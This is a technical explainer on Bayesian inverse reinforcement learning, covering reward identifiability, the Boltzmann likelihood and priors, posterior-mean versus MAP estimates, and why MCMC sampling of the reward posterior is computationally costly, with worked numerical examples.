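# Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning and Gaussian-process reward inference: how they work and why they scale poorly

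## The problem of inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses a record of an agent's behaviour, often a human expert's, to infer the reward that the agent is trying to obtain. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down the reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) lists uses that include predicting taxi routes, anticipating pedestrians, and teaching a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres from an expert's flights.

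Bayesian IRL returns a probability distribution over possible rewards instead of a single one. This is useful because behaviour rarely singles out one reward. The main practical weakness of Bayesian IRL is the amount of computing it needs. Both the ambiguity and the computing demands come from the basic set-up of the problem.

### Markov decision processes and planning

The usual model of an agent's situation is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities T(s,a,s'), each the chance of reaching state s' after taking action a in state s. A discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, makes a reward one step away count γ times as much as the same reward now. The reward function R gives each state a number, though in some formulations it also depends on the action or the next state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and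 an optimal policy maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards.

Suppose a mouse is in a corridor of three cells: left, middle and right. It can step left or right, and stepping into an end wall leaves it where it is. The right cell contains cheese and gives a reward of 1 for every step the mouse spends there. The other cells give 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. A mouse that stays with the cheese forever collects a total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If it starts in the middle cell and goes straight to the cheese, it arrives one step later, so the total is 0.9 × 10 = 9. From the left cell, which is two steps away, the total is 8.1.

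The Q-value Q*(s,a) does the same accounting for a single action. It is the expected discounted total from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. In the middle cell, stepping right has a Q-value of 9 and stepping left 7.29, because the mouse that steps left has to come back. Q-values obey the Bellman equation:

Q*(s,a) = R(s) + γ Σ_s' T(s,a,s') max_a' Q*(s',a')

In words, an action's value is the reward in the current state plus the discounted value of acting optimally from the next state, averaged over the states the action might lead to. The unknown Q-values appear on both sides of the equation, so it has to be solved for all states together. Solving it for one reward function is called a planning run.

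Value iteration is one standard way to solve the equation. It starts by setting the value of every state to 0, then repeatedly applies the right-hand side. In the corridor, the estimated values of the three cells are 0, 0 and 1 after one sweep, then 0, 0.9 and 1.9, then 0.81, 1.71 and 2.71. From there, each sweep removes a tenth of the remaining error, and it takes 66 sweeps in total to come within 0.01 of the true values.

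Policy iteration instead updates a whole policy at a time. It computes the value of each state under the current policy by solving a system of linear equations, one per state, then switches to a different action wherever one has a higher Q-value. If the mouse begins with "always step left", the first round changes the action in the middle and right cells, the second changes it in the left cell, and the third changes nothing. This is trivial with three cells, but the value of the left cell depends on cheese two cells away, and in general planning has to cover the whole state space even when the question concerns one state.

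### The inverse problem and its two uses

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem of inferring a reward from behaviour to the control theorist Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether an observer of optimal control could recover the cost function behind it, and to economists of the 1970s who wanted to infer people's utility functions from their decisions. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*, posed it for machine learning as the task of determining the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of the agent's behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of the environment.

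Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, formulated this problem using MDPs. They assumed that everything about the MDP is known except the reward R, and that the expert's policy is optimal for R. They gave two algorithms for an observer who knows the entire policy and a third for the more realistic case, where the observer has only a finite set of recorded trajectories. Most later work, including the Bayesian work, addresses the realistic case. Its input is a set D of demonstrations, each a pair of a state and the action the expert took there.

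In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) distinguish two reasons for inferring a reward. In reward learning, the goal is to learn the reward itself. A biologist may want a model of what an animal values, or a poker program may use an estimate of how a human opponent weighs money against a liking for certain hands. In apprenticeship learning, the reward is used to find a policy that does well by the expert's own goal. Arora and Doshi explain that even a small change in the environment's dynamics can make a policy copied directly from the expert's actions unusable, whereas the reward still applies and can be used to plan a new policy.

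The two uses call for different measures of success. Arora and Doshi argue against scoring an inferred reward by its distance from the true one, since very different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. They also distrust counting the states where two policies disagree, because a single wrong action at a critical moment can ruin the task. They prefer to compare how much true reward each policy collects. That suits apprenticeship learning, where the method Abbeel and Ng present in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* aims to match the expert's performance and does not guarantee finding the expert's reward. It is of little use to the biologist, who wants to know the reward itself.

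### Why behaviour leaves the reward open

If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy collects the same total, so every policy is optimal and the all-zero reward is consistent with any behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016) list this ambiguity alongside two others in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Multiplying a reward by a positive number leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so the mouse takes the same route whether the cheese is worth 1 or 100. The observed behaviour may also be optimal under two substantively different rewards. For example, adding crumbs worth 0.5 to the middle cell would not change the mouse's best route.

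Ramachandran and Amir give a slightly more complex example. An expert's preferred action in state s1 leads back to s1 with probability 0.4 and to s2 or s3 with probability 0.3 each. A high reward at s1 would explain this preference, since the expert keeps returning there, but so would a high reward at s2 or s3.

A less obvious family of equivalent rewards comes from reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, let Φ be any function that gives each state a number, which they call a potential, and change the reward for moving from s to s' like this:

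R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Adding γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for each transition from s to s' does not change the optimal policy, whatever Φ is. In the discounted sum of rewards along any path, the γΦ(s') added on entering a state cancels the Φ(s') subtracted one step later on leaving it, because the later term is discounted by a further factor of γ. Only −Φ of the starting state remains, and it is the same for every path from that state. Every Q-value in state s therefore drops by Φ(s), so the ranking of the actions stays the same.

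In the corridor, let Φ be 5 in the middle cell and 0 in the others. Shaping adds 4.5 to the mouse's reward for entering the middle cell and subtracts 5 for leaving it. A mouse at the cheese now gets 5.5 for stepping back to the middle and only 1 for staying, but staying is still optimal. Someone who read the shaped reward as the mouse's likes and dislikes would conclude that it loves the middle of the corridor, and no observation of its behaviour in the corridor could refute that. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that apart from positive rescaling, shaping is the only change guaranteed to preserve optimal behaviour without further assumptions about the MDP.

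### What unlimited data would settle

These examples suggest that the inverse problem is hopeless, which is too strong. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that the constant reward is a misleading example, because it explains everything only if the expert is a perfect optimiser. Many models instead assume an expert who makes mistakes in a regular way. A Boltzmann-rational expert chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ*(s,a)), where the rationality coefficient β sets how reliably high-value actions win. Under a constant reward such an expert would act entirely at random, and an expert who visibly prefers some actions rules the constant reward out. The frequency of the mistakes also carries information, since it reveals how large the gaps between Q-values are. (It reveals them only in units of β. Doubling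 the reward and halving β gives exactly the same choices.)

Between 2021 and 2023 three groups worked out what remains ambiguous when the observer has unlimited data and so knows the expert's policy exactly. Cao and colleagues studied an agent that earns a small bonus, with weight λ, for keeping its choices random. Its best policy has much the same form as the Boltzmann expert's, with 1/λ in the place of β. They proved that for any such policy π, and for any function v that gives each state a number, exactly one reward makes π optimal and v the true value of each state:

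f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s' T(s,a,s') v(s')

The policy therefore does not constrain v. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk unknown numbers, but the policy has only n(k−1) independent numbers because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves n numbers free, or three of the six in the mouse's corridor. The terms in v are again shaping terms with Φ = −v, averaged over the next state.

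An observer cannot recover the reward from one policy because a Q-value combines the immediate reward with the value of what follows. Cao and colleagues showed that an observer who sees the same reward pursued under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward up to an added constant. They warn that the equations may be badly conditioned, in which case small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward.

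Kim and colleagues reached a more hopeful result for deterministic environments with a deadline. Enough time and exact knowledge of the expert's behaviour determine the reward up to a constant if the expert can get from any state-action pair to any other and the lengths of the possible loops have no common factor greater than one. A single place where the agent can stand still is enough to satisfy the condition on loops. They therefore advise a neuroscientist building a maze to give the mouse somewhere to stay put, as the end walls of the corridor do. This result is consistent with the count above, which assumed an endless future. As a deadline nears, the expert has less future to weigh, and the changes in its choices give information about the reward, much as observing it under a second discount factor would.

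The result may not hold when the environment is random. If every action leads to a uniformly random state, the best policy is the same whether or not one state holds a large prize, so no demonstration will reveal the prize. Cao and colleagues also extended the deadline result to random environments, provided that different sequences of actions lead the agent to divide its time among the states in sufficiently different ways.

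The most general account is that of Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They let the reward depend on the state, the action and the next state. For a Boltzmann-rational expert with known β, they proved that unlimited demonstrations leave open just these things:

- shaping by any potential Φ;
- moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping its average the same, so that two equally likely outcomes worth 1 each are indistinguishable from outcomes worth 2 and 0;
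- the reward of any transition that the expert can never reach.

Demonstrations from a perfectly optimal expert constrain the reward far less than demonstrations from a fallible one. They fit any reward that has the same best actions as the true reward in the states the expert visits, and they place almost no constraint on the reward elsewhere.

How much the remaining ambiguity matters depends on how the reward is used. All the rewards that fit a Boltzmann expert share the same optimal policies in the environment where the expert acted, so the ambiguity does no harm to an apprentice acting in that environment. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the principle that someone who wants only an optimal policy needs only a reward with the right optimal policies. The ambiguity can matter in a new environment, however.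 Skalse and colleagues proved that wherever the transition probabilities change, a reward that fitted the old environment perfectly can have any average value in the new one. This weakens the usual argument that rewards transfer better than policies, at least for rewards of this general form.

How precisely behaviour can identify a reward depends heavily on what the reward is allowed to depend on. If it may depend only on the current state, as in Ramachandran and Amir's model, different rewards can no longer be indistinguishable because their averages over the next state match, and most shaping is ruled out too. In the corridor, only shaping with a constant Φ is still possible, so knowing a Boltzmann mouse's policy and β exactly would determine the reward of every cell up to one constant added to all of them. A real observer knows neither exactly. Skalse and colleagues point out that data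 sets are finite and often small, and that people are rarely optimal or exactly Boltzmann-rational.

### One reward or a distribution

Most IRL methods deal with the ambiguity by adding a rule for choosing one reward. Maximum-margin methods, which go back to Ng and Russell, take the reward under which the expert's policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Maximum-entropy methods had become the most popular kind by the time of *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022). They assume that the expert is as random as the demonstrated behaviour allows and take the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable.

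Either rule ends in a point estimate, and a point estimate gives no hint of which features came from the demonstrations and which from the rule. The Bayesian alternative keeps every candidate reward and gives each a weight. Bayes' rule sets the weights:

P(R | D) = P(D | R) P(R) / P(D)

Here P(R) is the prior, the probability of the reward R before anyone has seen the expert act. The likelihood P(D | R) is the probability that an expert with that reward would produce the demonstrations D. Their product, divided by P(D), which is the same for every reward, is the posterior P(R | D). If one reward makes the demonstrations ten times as probable as another does, its odds relative to the other rise tenfold.

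Bayes' rule does not remove the ambiguity, because two rewards that predict identical behaviour have identical likelihoods. Their relative odds therefore stay the same as in the prior, however many demonstrations there are. The posterior does represent the ambiguity, and is wider where the demonstrations give less information about the reward.

Bayes' rule requires a formula for the likelihood, P(D | R). In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir based theirs on the Q-values of the candidate reward R. Evaluating each new candidate therefore means, in principle, solving its planning problem to get those Q-values.

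## The Bayesian model of 2007: prior, likelihood and posterior

### How an action becomes evidence

Ramachandran and Amir treat each recorded action as evidence about the expert's reward. They assume that the expert always tries to maximise its total discounted reward, and so never acts just to explore. A mouse that walked to the left end of the corridor to see what was there would violate this assumption, and its walk would be treated as evidence that it likes the left cell. They also assume that the expert's policy is stationary, meaning that the expert chooses in the same way whenever it is in a given state. A mouse that loses interest in cheese once it is full would violate this second assumption.

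If the policy is stationary, the recorded choices are independent of each other once the reward is fixed, so their probabilities multiply. For the probability of a single choice, Ramachandran and Amir use the Boltzmann-rational expert:

P(D | R) = Π_(s,a)∈D [ exp(βQ*(s,a)) / Σ_a' exp(βQ*(s,a')) ]

Q* is the optimal Q-value under the candidate reward R, and the sum over all available actions makes the probabilities in each state add up to 1. The name comes from physics, where the Boltzmann distribution gives the probability of each state of a system from its energy and temperature. In this model, 1/β corresponds to the temperature.

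The rationality coefficient β determines how much evidence one action gives about the reward. An expert choosing between two actions whose Q-values differ by 1 takes the better one 62% of the time if β is 0.5, 88% if β is 2, and over 99% if β is 5. Ramachandran and Amir treat β as a known number that expresses the observer's confidence in the expert. In *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (2011), Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis instead put a prior on β and infer it along with the reward.

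Q* is the value of an action followed by optimal behaviour, so the model makes the simplifying assumption that an expert who may make a mistake now evaluates each action as if it will make none later. A mouse that knew it was clumsy might avoid a ledge that a sure-footed mouse would walk along, and the model cannot represent that caution.

The full likelihood also includes the probability of each state transition in the demonstrations. These probabilities are the same for every candidate reward, so they cancel in the posterior, as Bajgar, Abate and colleagues show in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The researchers add that the Boltzmann expert is only one option. An observer could instead assume that the expert is perfectly rational apart from rare lapses, or irrational in some specific way, and only the likelihood would change.

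### A worked example with two destinations

Suppose an agent is in a start state with reward 0. Action a takes it to state A and action b takes it to state B, and it stays there forever. With γ = 0.5, staying in A is worth r_A + 0.5r_A + 0.25r_A + … = 2r_A. The agent reaches A one step later, which halves this value, so Q*(start,a) = r_A. Likewise, Q*(start,b) = r_B.

In this example, β is 2 and the pair (r_A, r_B) has only four candidate values, all equally likely at first. Under (1,0), the expert takes a with probability e²/(e² + e⁰) ≈ 0.881. The same formula gives the other likelihoods. After one observed a, each candidate's posterior probability is its prior times its likelihood, divided by the sum of these products over all four candidates. After three observed a's, the calculation is the same except that each likelihood is cubed.

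| Candidate (r_A, r_B) | Prior | Probability of a | Posterior after one a | Posterior after three a's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | 0.25 | 0.881 | 0.37 | 0.458 |
| (0,1) | 0.25 | 0.119 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| (1,1) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.084 |
| (2,1) | 0.25 | 0.881 | 0.37 | 0.458 |

Three observations nearly rule out (0,1), the candidate under which the expert prefers B. The probability of (1,1), under which the expert is indifferent, falls more slowly because an indifferent expert picks a three times in a row one time in eight. If the expert then took b once, the probability of (1,1) would rise from 0.084 to 0.275, because an expert is more likely to choose b when little is at stake.

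The candidates (1,0) and (2,1) always have equal likelihoods because the likelihood depends only on the difference r_A − r_B, which is 1 for both. More generally, as Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) note in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adding the same constant to all the Q-values in a state leaves the Boltzmann probabilities unchanged. Only the prior can therefore favour one candidate over the other. If each reward has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, (1,0) starts out e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable as (2,1), and no amount of data changes that ratio.

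Whether the rewards are (1,0) or (2,1) would matter if A closed and an apprentice had to choose between B and a third place known to be worth 0.5. The apprentice should choose the third place under (1,0) and B under (2,1).

### Why the sum over actions matters

The 2007 paper writes a normalising constant in place of the sum over actions, then absorbs it into one overall constant for the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir acknowledge that this overall constant is hard to compute, but argue that their sampling algorithm needs only the ratio of the posterior densities of two rewards, in which a constant cancels. P(D) cancels in this ratio, but the sum over actions does not, because it depends on the Q-values and therefore on the reward.

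Leaving out the sum in the example makes a candidate's weight exp(2r_A) after one observed a. The posterior probabilities become 0.105, 0.014, 0.105 and 0.776, and after three a's (2,1) has a probability of 0.995. The expert's choice of A over B is wrongly treated as evidence that A has a high absolute reward. Adding a constant to every reward raises every Q-value, so the version without the sum always favours larger rewards, up to whatever limit the prior sets.

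Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis called the unnormalised exponential "ad hoc" and probably the weakest point of the 2007 approach. They used the normalised version, which has since become standard.

### What each prior assumes

Unless they know something about the particular problem, Ramachandran and Amir assume that each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. They offer several distributions to choose from.

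The uniform prior makes every reward between −R_max and R_max equally likely. For observers who do not want to choose a limit, "Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" suggests an "improper" prior that gives the same density to every real number. This prior works badly with the normalised likelihood, because adding a constant to all the rewards changes neither of them. The posterior density therefore stays the same however large the constant is, so the posterior has no mean.

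The Gaussian and Laplace priors both encode the belief that most states have rewards near zero. The Gaussian density is proportional to exp(−r²/2σ²) and the Laplace density to exp(−|r|/2σ), where σ sets the width. A Laplace prior makes a single reward of 4 and four rewards of 1 equally probable, because only the total of the absolute values counts. A Gaussian prior with σ = 1 makes the four small rewards e⁶ ≈ 400 times as probable as the single large one. The Laplace prior is therefore better suited to a task in which only a few isolated states have large rewards.

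For tasks with a goal, where most states have low rewards and a few have high ones, Ramachandran and Amir propose a Beta prior with density proportional to

1 / √( (r/R_max)(1 − r/R_max) )

This density is U-shaped between 0 and R_max, with about 20% of the probability in the bottom tenth of the range and another 20% in the top tenth. It makes middling rewards unlikely, but because it is symmetric, a state is as likely to be a goal as to be empty. An asymmetric Beta distribution would fit their description better.

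None of these priors relates one state to another. The Ising prior, which Ramachandran and Amir borrow from the physics of magnets, does:

P(R) ∝ exp( −J Σ_(s,s') R(s)R(s') − H Σ_s R(s) )

The first sum runs over pairs of neighbouring states, and J sets how strongly neighbours influence each other. H shifts the overall level of the rewards. Ramachandran and Amir designed this prior for adventure games in which a player explores a dungeon, collecting treasure and avoiding guards and traps. Each state is a list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the player has the key and whether the door is locked, and neighbouring states differ in one fact. Neighbours usually have similar rewards, because once the player is picking up the treasure, whether the door is locked no longer matters. With the signs as printed, J must be negative to favour similar neighbours. If J is −1, two neighbours that both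 have reward 1 are e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable as a pair with rewards of 1 and −1.

### An older algorithm as a special case

Ramachandran and Amir state that if the expert's policy is optimal and the observer knows all of it, the earlier method of *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* returns the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate under a Laplace prior. The MAP estimate is the reward with the highest posterior density.

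Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, write out what Ng and Russell's method computes. Let a* be the expert's action in state s, and let W(s,a) be the average value of the next state after taking action a in s and then following the expert's policy. The method chooses the reward that maximises

Σ_s [ W(s,a*) − max_(a≠a*) W(s,a) ] − λ Σ_s |R(s)|

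subject to two constraints. The expert's action must be at least as good as any other in every state, and no reward may exceed R_max in absolute value. The first sum rewards a wide margin between the expert's action and the runner-up. The second penalises rewards that differ from zero, with a weight λ that the user chooses. Since the observer already knows the optimal policy, there is no planning problem to solve. Values under a fixed policy are linear in the reward, and the task reduces to a convex optimisation problem, which Zhu and colleagues solved for a gridworld of 256 cells in 1.65 seconds.

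The penalty term is the half of the correspondence with the MAP estimate that is exact. Maximising the posterior is the same as maximising the log-likelihood plus the log-prior, and the log of the Laplace prior is −Σ|R(s)|/2σ plus a constant. This is the penalty term with 1/2σ in place of λ. Ng and Russell's heuristic preference for simple rewards is thus equivalent to a prior belief that most rewards are close to zero.

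The other half is less exact, and the 2007 paper omits the proof. The margin in Ng and Russell's objective keeps growing as the gap between the actions widens, whereas the logarithm of a normalised Boltzmann probability levels off at 0 once the expert's action is nearly certain. In the two-destination example with rewards limited to the range from −1 to 1, Ng and Russell's method sets the rewards to the limits (1, −1) for any λ below 2 and sets both to 0 for any λ above 2. With a Laplace prior and σ = 1, the normalised posterior after one observation of a peaks where r_A exceeds r_B by only 0.55.

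Another difference is that the hard constraints assume the expert never makes mistakes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process* (2012) describes the posterior for such an expert under a Gaussian prior. It is the prior truncated to exclude all rewards under which some observed action would have been a mistake. With a finite β, no rewards are excluded, and those under which the expert made mistakes only become less probable.

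### The best policy for an uncertain reward

An observer who wants to learn the reward can take a standard estimate from the posterior, either the mean, which minimises the expected squared error, or the median, which minimises the expected absolute error. Ramachandran and Amir prefer both to the MAP estimate, because the posterior typically has several peaks and the highest may not be representative of the rest.

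For apprenticeship learning the goal is a good policy. Let V*(s,R) be the value of state s under the optimal policy for reward R, and V^π(s,R) its value under the apprentice's policy π. The policy loss is the value that the apprentice gives up, added over the states:

L(R,π) = Σ_s [ V*(s,R) − V^π(s,R) ]

Because R is unknown, the apprentice minimises the expected loss under the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir proved that it can do this by planning once, for the posterior mean of R, instead of comparing every policy against every possible reward.

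The proof starts from the fact that the values under a fixed policy solve a system of linear equations. If T^π is the matrix of transition probabilities under π, then

V^π(R) = (I − γT^π)⁻¹ R

so V^π is a linear function of the reward. The average of a linear function is the function of the average, which means that the policy's expected value over all the possible rewards equals its value under the mean reward E[R]. The expected loss is therefore

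E[L(R,π)] = Σ_s E[V*(s,R)] − Σ_s V^π(s,E[R])

The first sum does not depend on π, so the apprentice only has to maximise the second. The optimal policy for the reward E[R] does this, since it maximises the value of every state at once.

In the two-destination example, the posterior mean after one observed a is (1.32, 0.63). The apprentice can plan with this mean even though it is not one of the four candidates. Going to A loses reward only if the true reward is (0,1), so its expected loss in the start state is 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. Going to B loses 1 under both (1,0) and (2,1), for an expected loss of 0.74. The difference between the two losses, 0.69, equals the difference between the two mean rewards.

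Ramachandran and Amir state the theorem for all loss functions that combine the losses in different states using a p-norm. Their proof covers only p = 1, the plain sum above, and the result fails for p = 2, where the combined loss is the square root of the sum of squares. Suppose an apprentice has to fix its choices in two unrelated start states, and that two rewards are equally probable. In the first state, action a loses 1 under reward R₁ and action b loses 1.1 under R₂. In the second, a loses 1.1 under R₁ and b loses 1 under R₂. Each action loses nothing under the other reward. Planning for the mean reward leads to a in the first state and b in the second, for a combined loss of 1 whichever reward is true. Taking a in both states loses 1.49 under R₁ and nothing under R₂, which averages 0.74. With the 2-norm, the average loss is lower when the losses fall under the same reward, but the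 mean reward contains no information about which losses occur together.

The theorem makes the posterior easy to use, but someone who only wants the lowest expected loss needs the full distribution only to compute its mean. As *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) points out, an agent that plans for the mean behaves as if it had no uncertainty.

### Choi and Kim's objection

In *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011), Choi and Kim argued that the posterior mean is a poor choice even for apprenticeship learning. It averages over all rewards, including infinitely many under which the expert's behaviour makes no sense. Choi and Kim showed that the optimal policy for this average reward can contradict the demonstrations.

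Their example is a chain of five states with γ = 0.9. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other always returns to the leftmost state. The true rewards are 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 in between, so the optimal policy is to try to move right from every state. The observer sees the expert do this in all five states and knows that the middle rewards are 0. The two end rewards have Gaussian priors centred on their true values and restricted to the range from 0 to 1. The optimal policy for the posterior mean nevertheless chooses the return action in the leftmost state. With uniform priors, it also does so in the second state. The MAP estimate gives the correct policy with either prior.

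Cutting the Gaussians off at 0 and 1 moves their means to about 0.47 for the left end and 0.54 for the right. The prior mean is therefore not quite the true reward, although Choi and Kim stress that the posterior mean goes wrong even though the two are equal. If the agent stays put when it tries to step off the end of the chain, moving right from the leftmost state is optimal only when the left reward is less than about a quarter of the right one. The prior mean is far from meeting this condition, and five observed actions are not enough to make the posterior mean meet it. The peak of the Gaussian prior is exactly at the true reward, which gives the MAP estimate an advantage in that version of the example.

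The rewards that make a given policy optimal satisfy a set of linear inequalities, so they form a convex region, and the average of any rewards inside it is also inside. The expert's actions can be suboptimal under the posterior mean only because the model allows for the expert's mistakes, which puts some of the posterior outside this region. In the chain, there is a real possibility under the posterior that the left end is worth a lot and the expert erred there. Returning to the left end therefore has the lower expected loss, as the theorem guarantees.

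The mean minimises the expected loss over the posterior, while the MAP estimate maximises the density at a single point, regardless of how much probability lies elsewhere. The MAP estimate can therefore lead to a worse choice. Suppose that in the two-destination problem (1,0) has a probability of 0.4, while (0,1), (0,2) and (0,3) have 0.2 each. An apprentice that uses the MAP estimate, (1,0), goes to A, with an expected loss of 1.2. If it uses the mean reward, (0.4, 1.2), it goes to B, with an expected loss of 0.4.

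Choi and Kim also compared the estimates in experiments on gridworlds of 576 and 1,024 cells. They divided each grid into square regions, with one unknown reward weight per region, and provided ten demonstrations of 50 steps. Both estimates used the same Boltzmann likelihood. The table gives the error in the weights and the value lost by the resulting policy; lower is better for both.

| Cells, regions | Prior | Weight error, mean | Weight error, MAP | Value lost, mean | Value lost, MAP |
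|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 576, 36 | Gaussian | 0.86 | 0.83 | 2.21 | 0.16 |
| 576, 144 | Gaussian | 1.36 | 1.30 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| 1,024, 64 | Gaussian | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 1,024, 256 | Gaussian | 1.71 | 1.62 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| 576, 36 | Uniform | 3.27 | 4.45 | 1.38 | 0.13 |
| 576, 144 | Uniform | 5.67 | 8.46 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 1,024, 64 | Uniform | 3.78 | 5.68 | 0.35 | 1.63 |
| 1,024, 256 | Uniform | 7.89 | 10.50 | 2.24 | 1.34 |

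Choi and Kim describe the MAP estimate as consistently better than the posterior mean on both weight error and value loss, but this holds only under the Gaussian prior, from which they drew the true weights. Under the uniform prior, the mean has the smaller weight error in every case, and the MAP estimate loses less value in three cases out of four.

In the Gaussian rows, the mean loses more value even though the prior is correct. This is consistent with the theorem, which also requires the right likelihood and the exact mean. The likelihood assumes an expert who makes mistakes, but the experts in these tests were optimal, and a sampling algorithm can only approximate the mean. Copying an optimal expert's action is always right, so a method that sticks closely to the demonstrations has an advantage, which would be smaller if the expert made mistakes.

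A simulated car race with 3,150 states gave a similar result. The MAP estimate and the mean both recovered the preferences of a driver who liked to go slowly. Both overestimated how much another driver liked speed, and the mean had the larger error. The expert reached the goal in about 20 steps, while the policy from the MAP estimate took 25 on average. The policy from the mean took 33 because it spent longer driving fast around the track.

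Choi and Kim use gradient ascent on the posterior to find the MAP estimate, though the search may stop at a local maximum. They also show that several methods that seem unrelated to Bayesian inference, including maximum-entropy IRL, are equivalent to MAP estimation with a suitable prior and likelihood. The drawback of their approach is that it goes back to a point estimate of the reward.

The disagreement has continued. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) repeats the warning that the mean may contradict the expert, while *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) cites the 2007 theorem as the reason for using the mean.

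### The experiments of 2007

Ramachandran and Amir tested their model against Ng and Russell's algorithm on randomly generated MDPs with between 10 and 1,000 states, drawing the true rewards from a Gaussian. They simulated two kinds of expert. One learned its policy by trial and error, and they stopped it a little short of the optimum. The other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. For the Bayesian method, they used a uniform prior and estimated the posterior mean with PolicyWalk, a sampling algorithm they introduced in the same paper.

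With both kinds of expert, the Bayesian method's rewards were closer to the true ones and its policies lost less value. The paper reports these results only as graphs. Neither expert was Boltzmann-rational and the prior had the wrong shape, so the method did not need its assumptions to be exactly right. But it was compared with only one other method, which was designed for a perfect expert.

In a test with 16 states, Ramachandran and Amir also checked the posterior itself. They generated many random rewards, kept those that led the expert to produce the same trajectory, and plotted them next to samples from the posterior. The two sets of points looked alike. For the adventure games, they filled dungeons with objects from a common-sense knowledge database. The Ising prior recovered the rewards better than the uniform and Gaussian priors.

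Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis got less encouraging results when they ran the 2007 method on random MDPs and mazes with Boltzmann-rational experts. On average, its policies were no better than the expert's behaviour. Their own method, which used the normalised likelihood and inferred β, consistently outperformed the expert. An apprentice can do this by inferring what a fallible expert wants and pursuing it without the expert's mistakes. The two methods differed in several ways, so the comparison does not show how much of the gap was caused by the missing sum over actions. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis suspected that the prior was responsible. They also found that the 2007 method's performance depended most on the reward at which sampling began. It did best when started from the output of Ng and Russell's algorithm, which sampling then improved only slightly.

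## Sampling the posterior, and why it takes so much computing

An observer with only four candidate rewards can calculate the posterior by hand, as in the two-destination example. In most problems each state's reward can be any number in a range, so there are infinitely many candidates. Limiting each reward to ten possible values would still leave 10¹⁰⁰ candidates for a gridworld of 100 cells. Ramachandran and Amir therefore draw random samples from the posterior and estimate its mean by their average. The average of 100 independent samples is typically off by about a tenth of the posterior's standard deviation, however many states there are, but independent samples are difficult to get.

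### Markov chain Monte Carlo

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws samples from a distribution by taking a random walk through the candidates. In its simplest form, the Metropolis algorithm of 1953, each step begins with a proposal to move from the current reward R to a randomly chosen nearby reward R'. The algorithm accepts the proposal with probability

min{ 1, P(R' | D) / P(R | D) }

and otherwise stays at R for another turn. It always accepts a move to a more probable reward and sometimes accepts a move to a less probable one. In the long run, the share of turns it spends at each reward equals that reward's posterior probability. P(D) cancels in the ratio, so the observer never has to sum over all the candidates.

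In the two-destination example, the posterior probability after observing a once was 0.37 for (1,0) and 0.05 for (0,1). A walk at (0,1) always accepts a proposal to move to (1,0), while a walk at (1,0) accepts the reverse proposal with probability 0.05/0.37 ≈ 0.135. If the walk spends 37% of its turns at (1,0) and 5% at (0,1), it moves equally often in both directions, because 0.37 × 0.135 ≈ 0.05 × 1. This holds for every other pair of candidates, so a walk that has reached the posterior proportions keeps them.

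The walk's first samples reflect its starting point more than the posterior, so users discard them as a warm-up. The later samples are still tightly correlated, because each is a small step from the one before. Larger steps do not necessarily help. Bajgar and colleagues explain in their 2024 paper that large random jumps mostly land on improbable rewards, so the walk rejects them and stays where it is.

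A rough calculation shows how much the correlation matters. Suppose the posterior for each state's reward spans a range of 2, and each step changes one state's reward by 0.1, up or down. Crossing the range would take 20 moves in one direction, but a random walk keeps doubling back, so it takes about 20² = 400. With nine states, any particular reward changes only about once every nine steps, so one roughly independent sample takes about 3,600 steps. With 100 states, it takes about 40,000. Bajgar and colleagues collected a million samples from a walk of this kind on a grid of nine cells, which by this estimate were equivalent to about 280 independent samples.

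Samplers that use the gradient of the posterior to choose their moves produce much less correlated samples, but some correlation remains. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes experiments with such a sampler that discarded 100 warm-up steps, collected 200 samples and then generally kept only 50 of them to reduce the correlation. The researchers reran the sampler from scratch after each new demonstration.

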